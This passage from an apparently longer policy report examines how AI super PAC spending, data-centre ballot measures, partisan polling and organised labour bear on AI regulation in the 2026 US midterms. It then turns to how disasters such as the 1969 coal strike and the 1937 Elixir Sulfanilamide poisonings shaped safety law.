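*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two AI super PAC networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent most of their money on primaries, $50.7 million in all. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The biggest fight was over the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th District. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, co-author of the state's frontier AI law, while Leading the Future put over $8.1 million into defeating him.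 Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future may have frightened other legislators away from writing AI laws, but it did not get an opponent of AI safety rules into that seat.

The following races were among the most closely fought in November. The amounts and results come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

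| Race | Spending | Source of the money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8m for Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre PAC | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | Conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Leading the Future | Conceded, trailing 46.8% to 50.1% |
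| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida 25th | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Public First | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Alabama 2nd | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Public First | Lost the general election |
| Nebraska Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Colorado 8th | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Public First | Evans lost |

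Public First got the result it wanted in two of its four races and Leading the Future in one of four. Party explains the outcomes far better than AI policy does. The Democrat won in seven of the eight rows, whichever candidate the money favoured, in a year when Republicans were losing across the country. These races are weak evidence that voters punished either camp for its position on AI.

Win rates can also overstate a super PAC's influence on elections. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that super PACs pad their records by giving modest sums to candidates who are certain to win. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats. The donations had little effect on who won, but they may have earned goodwill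 from members who will vote on AI bills in 2027. The network still has just over $20 million.

### What the campaigns were about

When candidates talked about AI, they mostly talked about data centres. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports that campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on data-centre ads during the general election, almost all of them negative. The firm that tracked the ads could not identify one that made an overtly positive case. In *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 federal and governors' races with ads on "tech accountability". Some of those ads warned about the dangers of AI, but the most common themes were the cost of living and political corruption.

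It is hard to say how many votes any of this moved. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue for them. But Adam Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found AI last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Both findings can be right, because a voter can have several top issues but only one main reason for a vote, and someone angry about a data centre may not think of it as "AI".

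If 1% of voters decide on AI alone, and four in five of them choose the same candidate, that candidate's lead grows by 0.6 points. Annie Andrews, who nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline", won South Carolina by 4.4 points, so a shift of that size would not have changed the result. If Buchanan's figure is right, premise 3 is nearly false.

Politicians may still act on majority support, because they respond to what they believe made someone lose a seat. In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million on data-centre ads. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reports that an internal memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned the technology industry that a defeat there for Senator Jon Husted would make politicians nationwide wary of the industry. Husted lost, and although a national swing against his party may well account for that, a senator facing re-election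 in 2028 might not want to risk siding with the industry.

Polls disagreed about which party voters preferred on AI, and neither party had a secure lead. In mid-September, a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge, which Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) called their only silver lining in the survey. Within days, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a significant Democratic advantage. By October, the Democrats' lead was small and many people were unsure or trusted neither party, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). After the election, the campaign group Climate Power announced a 21-point Democratic advantage among battleground voters, but its question was about data centres rather than AI itself (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit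 poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026).

Democrats won both chambers of Congress (Associated Press, *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress*, MPR News, 2026). They will chair the committees and can open investigations, which the president can't veto. Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). But a statute still has to get past Senate Republicans and Trump's veto. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), think the result could bring a federal standard even though AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign.

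### The data-centre votes

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Here public opinion did become law, and Wilson's grid helps explain why. A data centre's neighbours can see the harm it does them. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters were worried about energy bills, land use and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. People who share a substation and a water supply can organise far more easily than 260 million people who share a slightly lower risk of catastrophe. A ballot measure also lets voters decide directly, without going through a committee chair or president.

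These 41 places were not a random sample, since a measure tends to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. But opposition extended well beyond them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) described exit polls in which big majorities of voters opposed data centres in their own communities.

There are good reasons to doubt that opposition to data centres will become support for rules on AI models. A town that blocks a data centre has solved its own problem, and the company can build elsewhere and train the same model. Members of Congress have little to offer these voters, because the federal government has little role in permitting data centres, as Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NPR. The winning candidates' promises were also local. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas,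 Senator-elect James Talarico wanted to end a state sales-tax exemption and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium on data centres. Neither measure would require developers to test their models. Some opponents of AI regulation could also join the campaign against a local site, while construction unions may want the jobs it brings.

Still, the anger may extend beyond data centres. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek's webinar that voters weren't angry about one specific thing AI was doing but felt that the world was slipping out of their control. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. The local campaigns have also produced experienced organisers and elected politicians known for standing up to technology firms, and a policy entrepreneur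 could use both.

Opposition to data centres will therefore probably affect the legislative agenda much more than the content of a law. A better test will come in 2027, when legislators who campaigned against data centres decide whether to sponsor rules on AI models or only on electricity prices.

### Whether AI becomes a party issue

The parties seem to be separating on AI. In a September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap among politicians is clearest on data centres. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that Newsweek rated members of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), with Republicans averaging 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. AI-sceptic groups spent $9 million attacking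 Republicans and under $1 million on Democrats.

Advertising on data centres also appears to have split by party. From January to August, ads for each party's candidates cost about $22 million. In the general election, Democrats spent $140 million and Republicans $28 million. The early balance is weak evidence of agreement between the parties, because much of the Republican spending reflected a dispute within the party. More than half of it went to Georgia, where six of the nine ads in the governor's race attacked one Republican, Burt Jones, who lost the June primary runoff to another.

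The evidence on the other side concerns policy more than personalities. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, but 86% of Democrats and only 18% of Republicans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% of respondents preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails, a share too large to come from one party. Republican politicians are divided too. Greg Abbott, the outgoing Republican governor of Texas, called for restrictions on data centres, and both super PAC networks run an arm for each party.

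Republican voters might change their views on AI if it becomes a test of loyalty. Gabriel Lenz found in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) that voters often adopt the policy positions of politicians they already support, instead of choosing politicians who share their positions. If Trump attacks a Democratic AI bill by name, the 73% could shrink.

How much this would hurt a bill depends on who holds power. A party that controls both Congress and the presidency may find it easier to pass a law on an issue associated with that party. In 2027 and 2028 the Democrats will control Congress but not the presidency, so each Republican senator who comes to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause makes a law less likely.

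### The case for slow lawmaking

The gap between opinion and law may also protect the public from its own mistakes. *Federalist* No. 63 (1788), usually attributed to James Madison, defended the Senate as a guard against the people's own "temporary errors and delusions". Bryan Caplan made a modern version of the argument in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). One vote almost never decides an election, he argued, so a voter loses practically nothing by holding a mistaken belief and has little reason to check it. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described in 1999 how alarming claims gain credibility as people repeat them, until governments spend heavily on small risks.

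Some of the AI polling supports this view, since Demand Progress found less support for safety rules when a question mentioned slower progress. Opinion also moves quickly. Navigator Research found that favourable views of AI rose from 42% to 46% in a month, while unfavourable views fell from 51% to 45%. If Congress passed a burdensome law in a month when AI was unpopular, the same veto points would make it hard to repeal, and patients waiting for an AI-designed drug might suffer for years.

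Veto points favour whoever is organised enough to use them, regardless of what a policy costs. A low-cost rule that five rich companies dislike can fail in committee, while a state gives data centres an expensive tax break with little argument. People don't give up a demand just because Congress blocks it. Some expressed theirs through the 40 local votes, in which nobody had to compare the cost of a cancelled data centre with the benefits of AI to the rest of the country.

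Delay is most useful when a mistaken law would be hard to undo and the harm from waiting would be easy to repair. With the most dangerous AI models, the law may be easier to undo than the harm from waiting, though people who agree about Congress can still disagree about this. Legislators who fear a permanent mistake can also give the law an expiry date, a more precise remedy than delay, so that a later Congress has to vote on it again.

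## Organised labour and AI regulation

Many people want AI rules, but they are mostly unorganised and face a small number of well-organised companies that would pay for those rules. Unions are among the few mass organisations that could narrow this gap, because they have staff, money and millions of members, many of whom expect AI to change or eliminate their jobs. Labour mobilisation means collective action by workers to change how companies build or use AI, through bargaining, strikes, political campaigns or public warnings. Its effect on the law depends on how much power the workers have and how they want to use it.

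### Where workers' power comes from

In *Forces of Labor* (2003), the sociologist Beverly Silver distinguished the power of workers who are hard to replace from the power of workers who can halt production. A researcher who knows how to train a frontier model has the first kind, because few other people can do the job. Dockworkers have the second kind, because although an employer might replace any one of them, together they can close a port and impose costs on every business waiting for a container.

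Organisation also gives workers power. Unions collect dues, pay lobbyists, canvass voters and can promise or withhold an endorsement. Public sympathy helps too, but it varies by occupation. A nurse who complains that software overrules her judgement will get more sympathy than a highly paid engineer with the same complaint.

Few groups have all four. AI researchers are scarce but mostly don't belong to unions. Teachers have large unions and a good deal of sympathy, but closing the schools would cost an AI developer almost nothing. AI can also weaken the power workers get from scarcity and from stopping work, because software that does part of a job makes them easier to replace and helps employers keep operating during a strike. Workers in exposed occupations may therefore have their best chance to bargain before the technology works well.

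### Three different aims

Discussions of "labour's position on AI" often conflate three aims: protecting particular jobs, gaining a say over AI at work, and regulating AI developers. A nurses' union, for example, could ask a hospital not to cut staff when it buys diagnostic software, ask it to give nurses the right to overrule the software, or ask Congress to require the underlying model's developer to submit to independent tests. The hospital can grant the first two requests without the developer changing anything, and only the third would contribute to comprehensive AI governance.

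The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, want a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and autonomous truck, according to *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026). This would save jobs and also restrict what developers of driverless vehicles can sell, though only in one sector. The head of the truck company Aurora replies that trucking is dangerous and that the Teamsters are misguided. If driverless trucks are in fact safer, a rule that saves drivers' jobs could lead to more deaths, so a union's aims can conflict with the public's even when both are described as safety.

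### The coal strike of 1969

American coal miners once used a disaster to win a strong federal law, and the order of events shows roughly what their strike added.

On 11 September 1968, President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress for a new mine safety act. Johnson wrote in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1968) that more than 80% of underground coal mines had violated federal safety standards the year before, and that inspectors had no effective penalties. His bill proposed criminal penalties, inspections at the coal face and the first federal health standards for dust. His summary of the bill included no payments to miners who already had black lung, the disease that coal dust causes. Congress did not pass the bill.

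Ten weeks later, an explosion at a mine near Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men. On national television, politicians and Tony Boyle, the president of the United Mine Workers, defended the company, according to e-WV's *Black Lung Movement*. Senator Robert Byrd said the disaster had "made it certain" that Congress would consider new mine safety bills, according to the Byrd Center. But Byrd himself asked for federal money to develop safer technology, which mine owners could easily have accepted.

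The explosion also did little by itself for men with black lung, who were dying slowly and out of sight. Miners had been asking their union since 1942 to take up the disease. In December 1968 a few of them formed the Black Lung Association and hired a lawyer to draft a state compensation bill. The association's first president, Charles Brooks, put up his house to help pay for it, one of the founders told Southern Exposure (1984). According to Nyden's *Rank-and-File Rebellions in the Coalfields, 1964-80*, union officials fought the association, and one district president warned that members who joined could be expelled.

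By mid-February the bill was stuck in a state legislative committee. Then a miner at one pit emptied the water from his lunch pail, a traditional signal to walk out, and the whole shift left. Nyden's history describes what followed.

| 1969 | Miners on strike | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| 18 February | One mine | Stuck in committee |
| 21 February | 12,000 | Still in committee |
| 25–26 February | 30,000 | Committee releases a weak version |
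| 28 February | Still growing | House passes a stronger version, 94–1 |
| 5 March | 40,000 of the state's 43,000 | Senate starts debate, then passes a weaker version |
| 8 March | Strike continues | Both chambers agree on a final version |
| 12 March | Strike ends | Governor signs |

When Governor Arch Moore offered to take the matter up in July if the bill failed, strikers interrupted him and answered "No law, no work" (Peeks, 1969, *Coal Miners Sound Call Of "No Law, No Work"*). Accounts of what they won differ. Nyden describes tough dust controls and a compensation fund, while a legislator told Southern Exposure that his colleagues had "cut the heart out of it". In both accounts, West Virginia recognised black lung as a disease for which miners could claim compensation.

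The federal act followed on 30 December. Inspectors had to visit every underground mine four times a year and could close one that threatened lives, according to the Mine Safety and Health Administration's summary, *Federal Coal Mine and Safety Act of 1969*. Congress also wrote a dust limit into the statute, initially 3.0 milligrams per cubic metre of air, and created federal payments for disabled miners and for widows. Comprehensive AI governance would require this kind of law across many industries rather than one.

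The strike's most likely contribution was compensation. Johnson had not listed it, an explosion was no particular reason to introduce it, and it was the miners' main demand. The inspection powers and dust standards are harder to credit to the strike, because Johnson had already proposed both. Still, a 1951 explosion that killed 119 miners had produced only a "loophole-ridden bill", according to e-WV's *Coal Mine Health and Safety Legislation*. Ken Hechler, the former congressman who wrote it, attributes the different outcome in 1969 to television, the widows' visit to Washington, campaigning doctors, the strike, and skilled drafters in his own office and Ralph Nader's. Hechler was one of the campaigners, and a single case can't show how much each factor contributed.

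Nyden thinks the threat of a larger strike across several states helped persuade Congress. When President Richard Nixon threatened a veto over the compensation programme, 1,200 workers walked out, according to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. But the bill had passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 389 to 4, so Congress could probably have overridden a veto anyway.

Unions also mattered after the law passed. Deaths in coal mining accidents fell from 260 in 1970 to 16 in 2014, far faster than the number of miners fell. Black lung also declined, but then returned. *A Scourge Returns* (Arnold, 2016) reports that the prevalence of its most severe form among miners with at least 25 years underground rose from 0.33% in 2000 to 3.23% in 2012. Terry Lilly, a former foreman, told Arnold that mine officials had instructed him to alter dust measurements. He said he had felt able to stop unsafe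 work when the union was stronger. Thinner coal seams, which release more silica, are another likely cause of the disease's return, but an inspector who comes four times a year depends on what workers are willing to report on the other days.

The miners could shut down the companies that were harming them. Most workers worried about AI lack that power. Actors, for example, can shut down a film studio but not OpenAI. Electricians could delay OpenAI's data centres, but they earn their living from building them.

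### What unions have won on AI

The best-known contracts came from Hollywood in 2023, after writers struck for 148 days and actors for 118. The writers' contract doesn't allow studios to count AI as a writer or treat AI text as source material. This protects pay, because writers can earn less for adapting existing material than for writing an original script. Studios must tell writers when they hand them AI-generated text, and they can't require writers to use AI. The contract didn't settle whether studios may train AI on scripts, but the union reserved its right to argue that they may not.

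For actors, the main issue was the digital replica, a computer-generated copy of a performer's voice or likeness. Studios now need the performer's consent, based on a reasonably specific description of the intended use, and must pay the performer. The 2023 contract gave actors less protection against synthetic performers, artificial characters that aren't copies of any one person. A studio that wanted to use one in place of a human actor had to notify the union and bargain, but the union could not veto the plan.

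Later contracts addressed these gaps. In 2025, after a strike of nearly a year, video-game performers won the right to suspend consent for new replica material during a strike, which makes it harder for an employer to use replicas of their voices to break the strike. Film and television actors ratified a new contract in June 2026, without a strike, that their leaders say protects them against synthetic actors, according to *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026). It runs for four years instead of the usual three, as does the contract that writers approved in April. The studios proposed the longer term, and the union accepted it after the studios offered enough in return, according to *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (SAG-AFTRA, 2026). Four years is a long time to keep the same AI terms, because the technology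 changes every few months.

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts fought over older kinds of automation. They struck for three days in October 2024, then agreed on pay and left automation for later talks. In December, Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly took their side. The contract they ratified in February 2025 keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and allows semi-automated cranes if employers add union jobs alongside them. The contract shows that workers who can stop trade may win substantial protections, but these cover only certain machines at certain ports until 2030.

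A contract binds only the employers who sign it, so unions have also turned to state legislatures. In 2024, New York passed a law that restricts state agencies' use of automated systems to displace their staff. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have kept human operators in heavy driverless trucks, and in 2025 he vetoed several more union-backed AI bills. In 2026, unions brought him nine AI bills and told him that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026).

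The new laws limit how employers can use AI to dismiss, overrule or watch workers. One of them, the No Robo Bosses Act, contains the first state ban on firing decisions made by AI alone (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*). Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that because her voice is hoarse, she struggles with software that scores her empathy. She called the signings a big win, even though the two vetoed bills were meant to protect health-care workers.

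The unions' threat probably contributed to Newsom's change of mind, but public concern about AI had also grown sharply since his 2025 vetoes, and he had his own reasons to be seen opposing Trump on AI. The protections mostly concern how employers use AI. A separate law Newsom signed the same month applies more directly to AI companies. It requires chatbot operators to assess risks before release, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

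### Why US labour is divided

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. According to *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026), the bill would pause the construction of data centres until federal safeguards are in place. At present, developers that dislike regulation benefit when Congress does nothing. Under a moratorium, inaction would hold up their expansion, giving them a reason to want safeguards passed.

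Construction workers would lose work long before anyone gained a safeguard, which largely explains how unions line up.

| Union or federation | Main interest | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Building trades | Construction work | Oppose moratoriums; signed agreements with OpenAI |
| American Federation of Teachers | Influence over AI in schools | Runs AI training with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic; does not back a national moratorium |
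| Teamsters | Driving jobs | Want a human operator in driverless vehicles |
| National Nurses United, university professors, flight attendants | Their members' working conditions | Back the moratorium bill |
| AFL-CIO, the main union federation | Unity among member unions | Seeks state limits on surveillance and on automated health-care decisions |

The building trades have a large and immediate interest in data-centre construction. Spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction, according to *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Excluding data centres, private spending on nonresidential construction was down nearly 8% in June from a year earlier. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI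 in March and an agreement in April covering a data-centre campus that OpenAI and Oracle are building in Michigan.

Bomey reports that electricians' and plumbers' unions have also joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in an alliance against moratoriums. Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* describes a coalition of building trades and businesses as seeking "common-sense" regulation of data-centre development. Rules on where and how to build data centres would fit that description without regulating AI models.

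The teachers' union has no construction jobs to protect, but it could lose funding from AI companies. In 2025, the three AI companies promised $23 million for its training academy, which gives teachers a say in how AI enters classrooms. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, said she didn't support a national moratorium, even though she had appeared at the event where Sanders presented the bill.

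Mills Rodrigo argues that these divisions have made national labour leaders reluctant to side with the many Americans who oppose local data centres, and that labour therefore can't build on victories such as November's local ballots. A federation that includes both electricians and nurses will tend to campaign on issues neither group objects to, such as limits on workplace surveillance.

Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) is more hopeful about the construction unions. It argues that AI companies need these unions' support because the public opposes data centres, and that the unions could ask for commitments on safety and jobs in return. The unions would then be using their power to stop work to make demands of the AI developers themselves. The best time to do this is before they sign a project labour agreement, since these agreements usually forbid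 strikes until the work is finished. The agreements already signed may have reduced the unions' leverage.

### Membership, bargaining law and pensions

Even a united labour movement would be fairly small. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 9.9% of US employees belonged to a union in 2024, compared with more than a quarter of workers in the late 1960s. In the private sector, only 5.9% did. Many people in jobs exposed to AI, such as office administration and software, have no union to negotiate for them.

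US law also discourages unions from addressing how companies build AI. Employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but the Supreme Court held in *First National Maintenance* (1981) that a company need not bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons, only over the effects on workers. Employers can argue similarly that they must negotiate the effects of an AI system but not the decision to buy it. The law also restricts strikes aimed at a company other than the workers' own employer, so nurses can't simply picket a hospital's software supplier to make it test its models. And it gives little protection to workers who strike to demand legislation. The 1969 coal strike was illegal, and it succeeded partly because no one could replace 40,000 miners.

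The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 brief in a series with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, recommends that Congress strengthen bargaining through bills such as the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form unions and to strike. The brief notes that unions have already negotiated limits on surveillance and protection against displacement. Stronger bargaining rights would probably produce more of both. They would do less for people whose employers don't use AI but who would be harmed by a disaster it caused.

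Pensions could give workers a reason to favour light regulation of AI companies, but members who need construction work this year are a stronger influence on union leaders. Mills Rodrigo notes that many workers' retirement savings now depend partly on the success of AI. If a fund keeps half its money in US shares, a third of those shares are in AI-linked companies, and the AI-linked shares fall by 30%, the fund loses about 5% of its value. That loss would hurt, but a requirement to test models is unlikely to make share prices fall that far, and in a traditional pension the employer has to cover much of any shortfall. Pension money can also help those who want more oversight, because shareholders can make demands of companies. In 2024, an AFL-CIO proposal that Apple report on its use of AI won 37.5% of the vote.

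### Germany's works councils

German workers have a legal right to a say over AI that most Americans can get only through a contract. Employees in a German workplace with at least five staff can elect a works council, a body separate from the union. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. Since 2021, a council assessing an AI system has also had the right to an outside expert paid by the employer.

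The right has limits even within the workplace. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The staff used private accounts that the employer couldn't access, so the court found that the employer had no means of monitoring them. Only about two-fifths of German employees have a works council.

Strong labour institutions may improve how employers use AI without bringing a country much closer to regulating the companies that build it. German works councils, for example, can stop an employer from using a chatbot to rank its staff, but they have no power over how an American company trains the chatbot. Germany's rules for developers come from the European Union's AI Act.

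### AI company staff as labour

The workers best placed to influence frontier developers are their own researchers and engineers, whose skills are scarce. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned within five days. However, the staff used their power to defend him against the board that was supposed to supervise him, and many of them owned equity whose value depended on the company's survival. Researchers' interests may therefore align with the firm's.

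Technology workers have sometimes opposed their employers. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped that pledge. Because the pledge was voluntary, Google could withdraw it once the pressure had passed, which it could not have done with a statute.

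AI company employees have also called for legislation in open letters. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees supported California's Senate Bill 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill the same month. Lawmakers may give such letters weight because the signatories have seen the systems from inside, but a letter doesn't put a company at risk of losing staff, as a threat to resign does. Staff have rarely made such threats in support of regulation.

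Employees of AI companies may help regulation mainly by providing information. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators. A month earlier, journalists had revealed that OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of departing staff who refused to sign such an agreement. The company then abandoned the practice.

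SB 53 closed part of this gap. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company hasn't broken any other law. But it covers only those whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety risks. A contractor, or an engineer on another team who notices a problem by chance, may not qualify. Some staff speak publicly despite the risk to themselves, as an Anthropic researcher did in September 2026.

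AI companies' staff may lose influence if AI systems take over more of the work of developing new ones, because a walkout would then do less harm to the company. Researchers who want binding rules therefore have a reason to press for them while their employers still depend on their work.

### Whether labour would settle for less

There is a strong case that any coalition for AI rules needs labour. Most voters stop following a law once it passes, but unions have staff who can follow the rulemaking and members who can report violations, as the coal miners did. Unions can also reach politicians whom AI safety groups can't. The Democrats will need several Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and many building-trades workers and Teamsters vote Republican. Trump's support for the dockworkers suggests that a Republican can oppose automation on workers' behalf without seeming to join a Democratic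 cause.

Organised labour has not been indispensable to the AI laws passed so far. Advocacy groups rather than unions sponsored SB 53, so a frontier disclosure law can pass without labour in the lead. A law letting officials keep a model off the market would meet far more resistance, and nobody has yet shown that one could pass Congress without a large organised constituency behind it.

Labour's history gives the best reason to expect less union support for AI regulation. In 1950, the United Mine Workers under John L. Lewis accepted the mechanisation of coal mining in return for a pension and health fund financed by a payment on each ton of coal. The new machines raised more dust, and many of the miners at the 1969 black lung rallies had breathed it. West Coast dockworkers made a similar deal in 1960, giving up their restrictions on machinery for guaranteed pay and early retirement. Union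 leaders who make these deals are doing their job, because they are elected to protect their members. A contract can deliver severance pay next year, whereas a federal regulator might take a decade and would protect non-members just as much.

Workplace victories could also weaken the coalition. An actor who has won control of her digital replica, for example, has less reason to lobby for model audits. But union members sometimes want more than their leaders do. The miners went on strike against their union's wishes, and Arria reports that union leaders who embrace AI are meeting resistance from their members.

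The 1969 act suggests a way to keep both aims together. Mine inspections alone might not have brought 40,000 men out on strike, but compensation did, and Congress passed the two in one law. A bill to regulate frontier developers could likewise include support for displaced workers, or let data-centre construction continue for companies that submit to independent audits. Each addition would win over a union that otherwise has little reason to care about frontier models, but it could also create new opponents. Nixon threatened to veto the 1969 act over the compensation, and a frontier bill that limited automated dismissal would give every large employer a reason to fight it.

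## How accidents have changed regulation in other industries

An explosion had already put mine safety in the news when coal miners struck in 1969, and many other safety laws have followed disasters. According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), scholars of regulation commonly say that new statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Some people who want AI rules expect an accident to bring them too, and several well-known cases support that hope. But some very deadly disasters have led to little or no law, and even in the well-known cases the accident was only one of the causes.

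### Focusing events, near misses and warning shots

The political scientist Thomas Birkland gave the standard definition of a focusing event in 1997. Under his definition, as summarised in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or community, or reveals that such harm is possible, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. The last condition matters because a company or agency that hears of a problem months before anyone else can prepare its explanation or keep quiet.

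Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) describes the theory as entirely "retrodictive", meaning that it explains the past without predicting the future. Birkland's own research looked for effects in the two years after an event.

Near misses can teach engineers a great deal, but they seldom prompt legislators to act, because few people outside the industry hear about them. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so the incident did little harm. Engineers at the company that had designed the reactor warned colleagues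 that operators elsewhere could make the same mistake. The company sent its other customers no new instructions, and eighteen months after the incident a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island.

Slow harms, such as black lung, lack the suddenness of a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even COVID-19 was not a focusing event in the strict sense, because experts had expected a pandemic and this one spread over months and across the whole world. They admit the boundary is blurred. In the 2014 Ebola epidemic, cases rose so quickly that the effect on politicians was much like that of a sudden disaster.

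People debating AI often use the term "warning shot" for a harm small enough to survive that reveals a larger danger. A focusing event is defined instead by the attention it draws, whether or not it reveals such a danger. A mass poisoning may get enormous attention without suggesting that anything worse is coming, while a laboratory accident may be a warning shot that only specialists notice.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists what a warning shot would need to bring about effective rules. It would have to come early enough, be vivid, sudden and surprising, and look to the public like the work of AI. It would have to turn people against further AI development rather than make them demand more AI as a defence. Advocates in the right positions would also need a policy ready. The essay concludes that an event meeting all these conditions may never come. A comment on *The myth of AI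 warning shots as cavalry* quotes a more basic doubt from the writer Gwern, that a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation. Two people can watch the same system misbehave and disagree about whether it is a sign of catastrophe or a bug that somebody can patch.

### From a poisoning to a statute

It usually takes five steps for an accident to lead to a law. People notice the accident, they blame something that a law could change, organised advocates take up the cause, a proposal is ready or nearly ready, and enough legislators vote for it. After the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings of 1937, all five steps took about eight months.

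Sulfanilamide was a new and effective drug against streptococcal infections. To sell it as a liquid, the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, reports that the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The American Medical Association identified the poison and warned the public through newspapers and radio. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists, who recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

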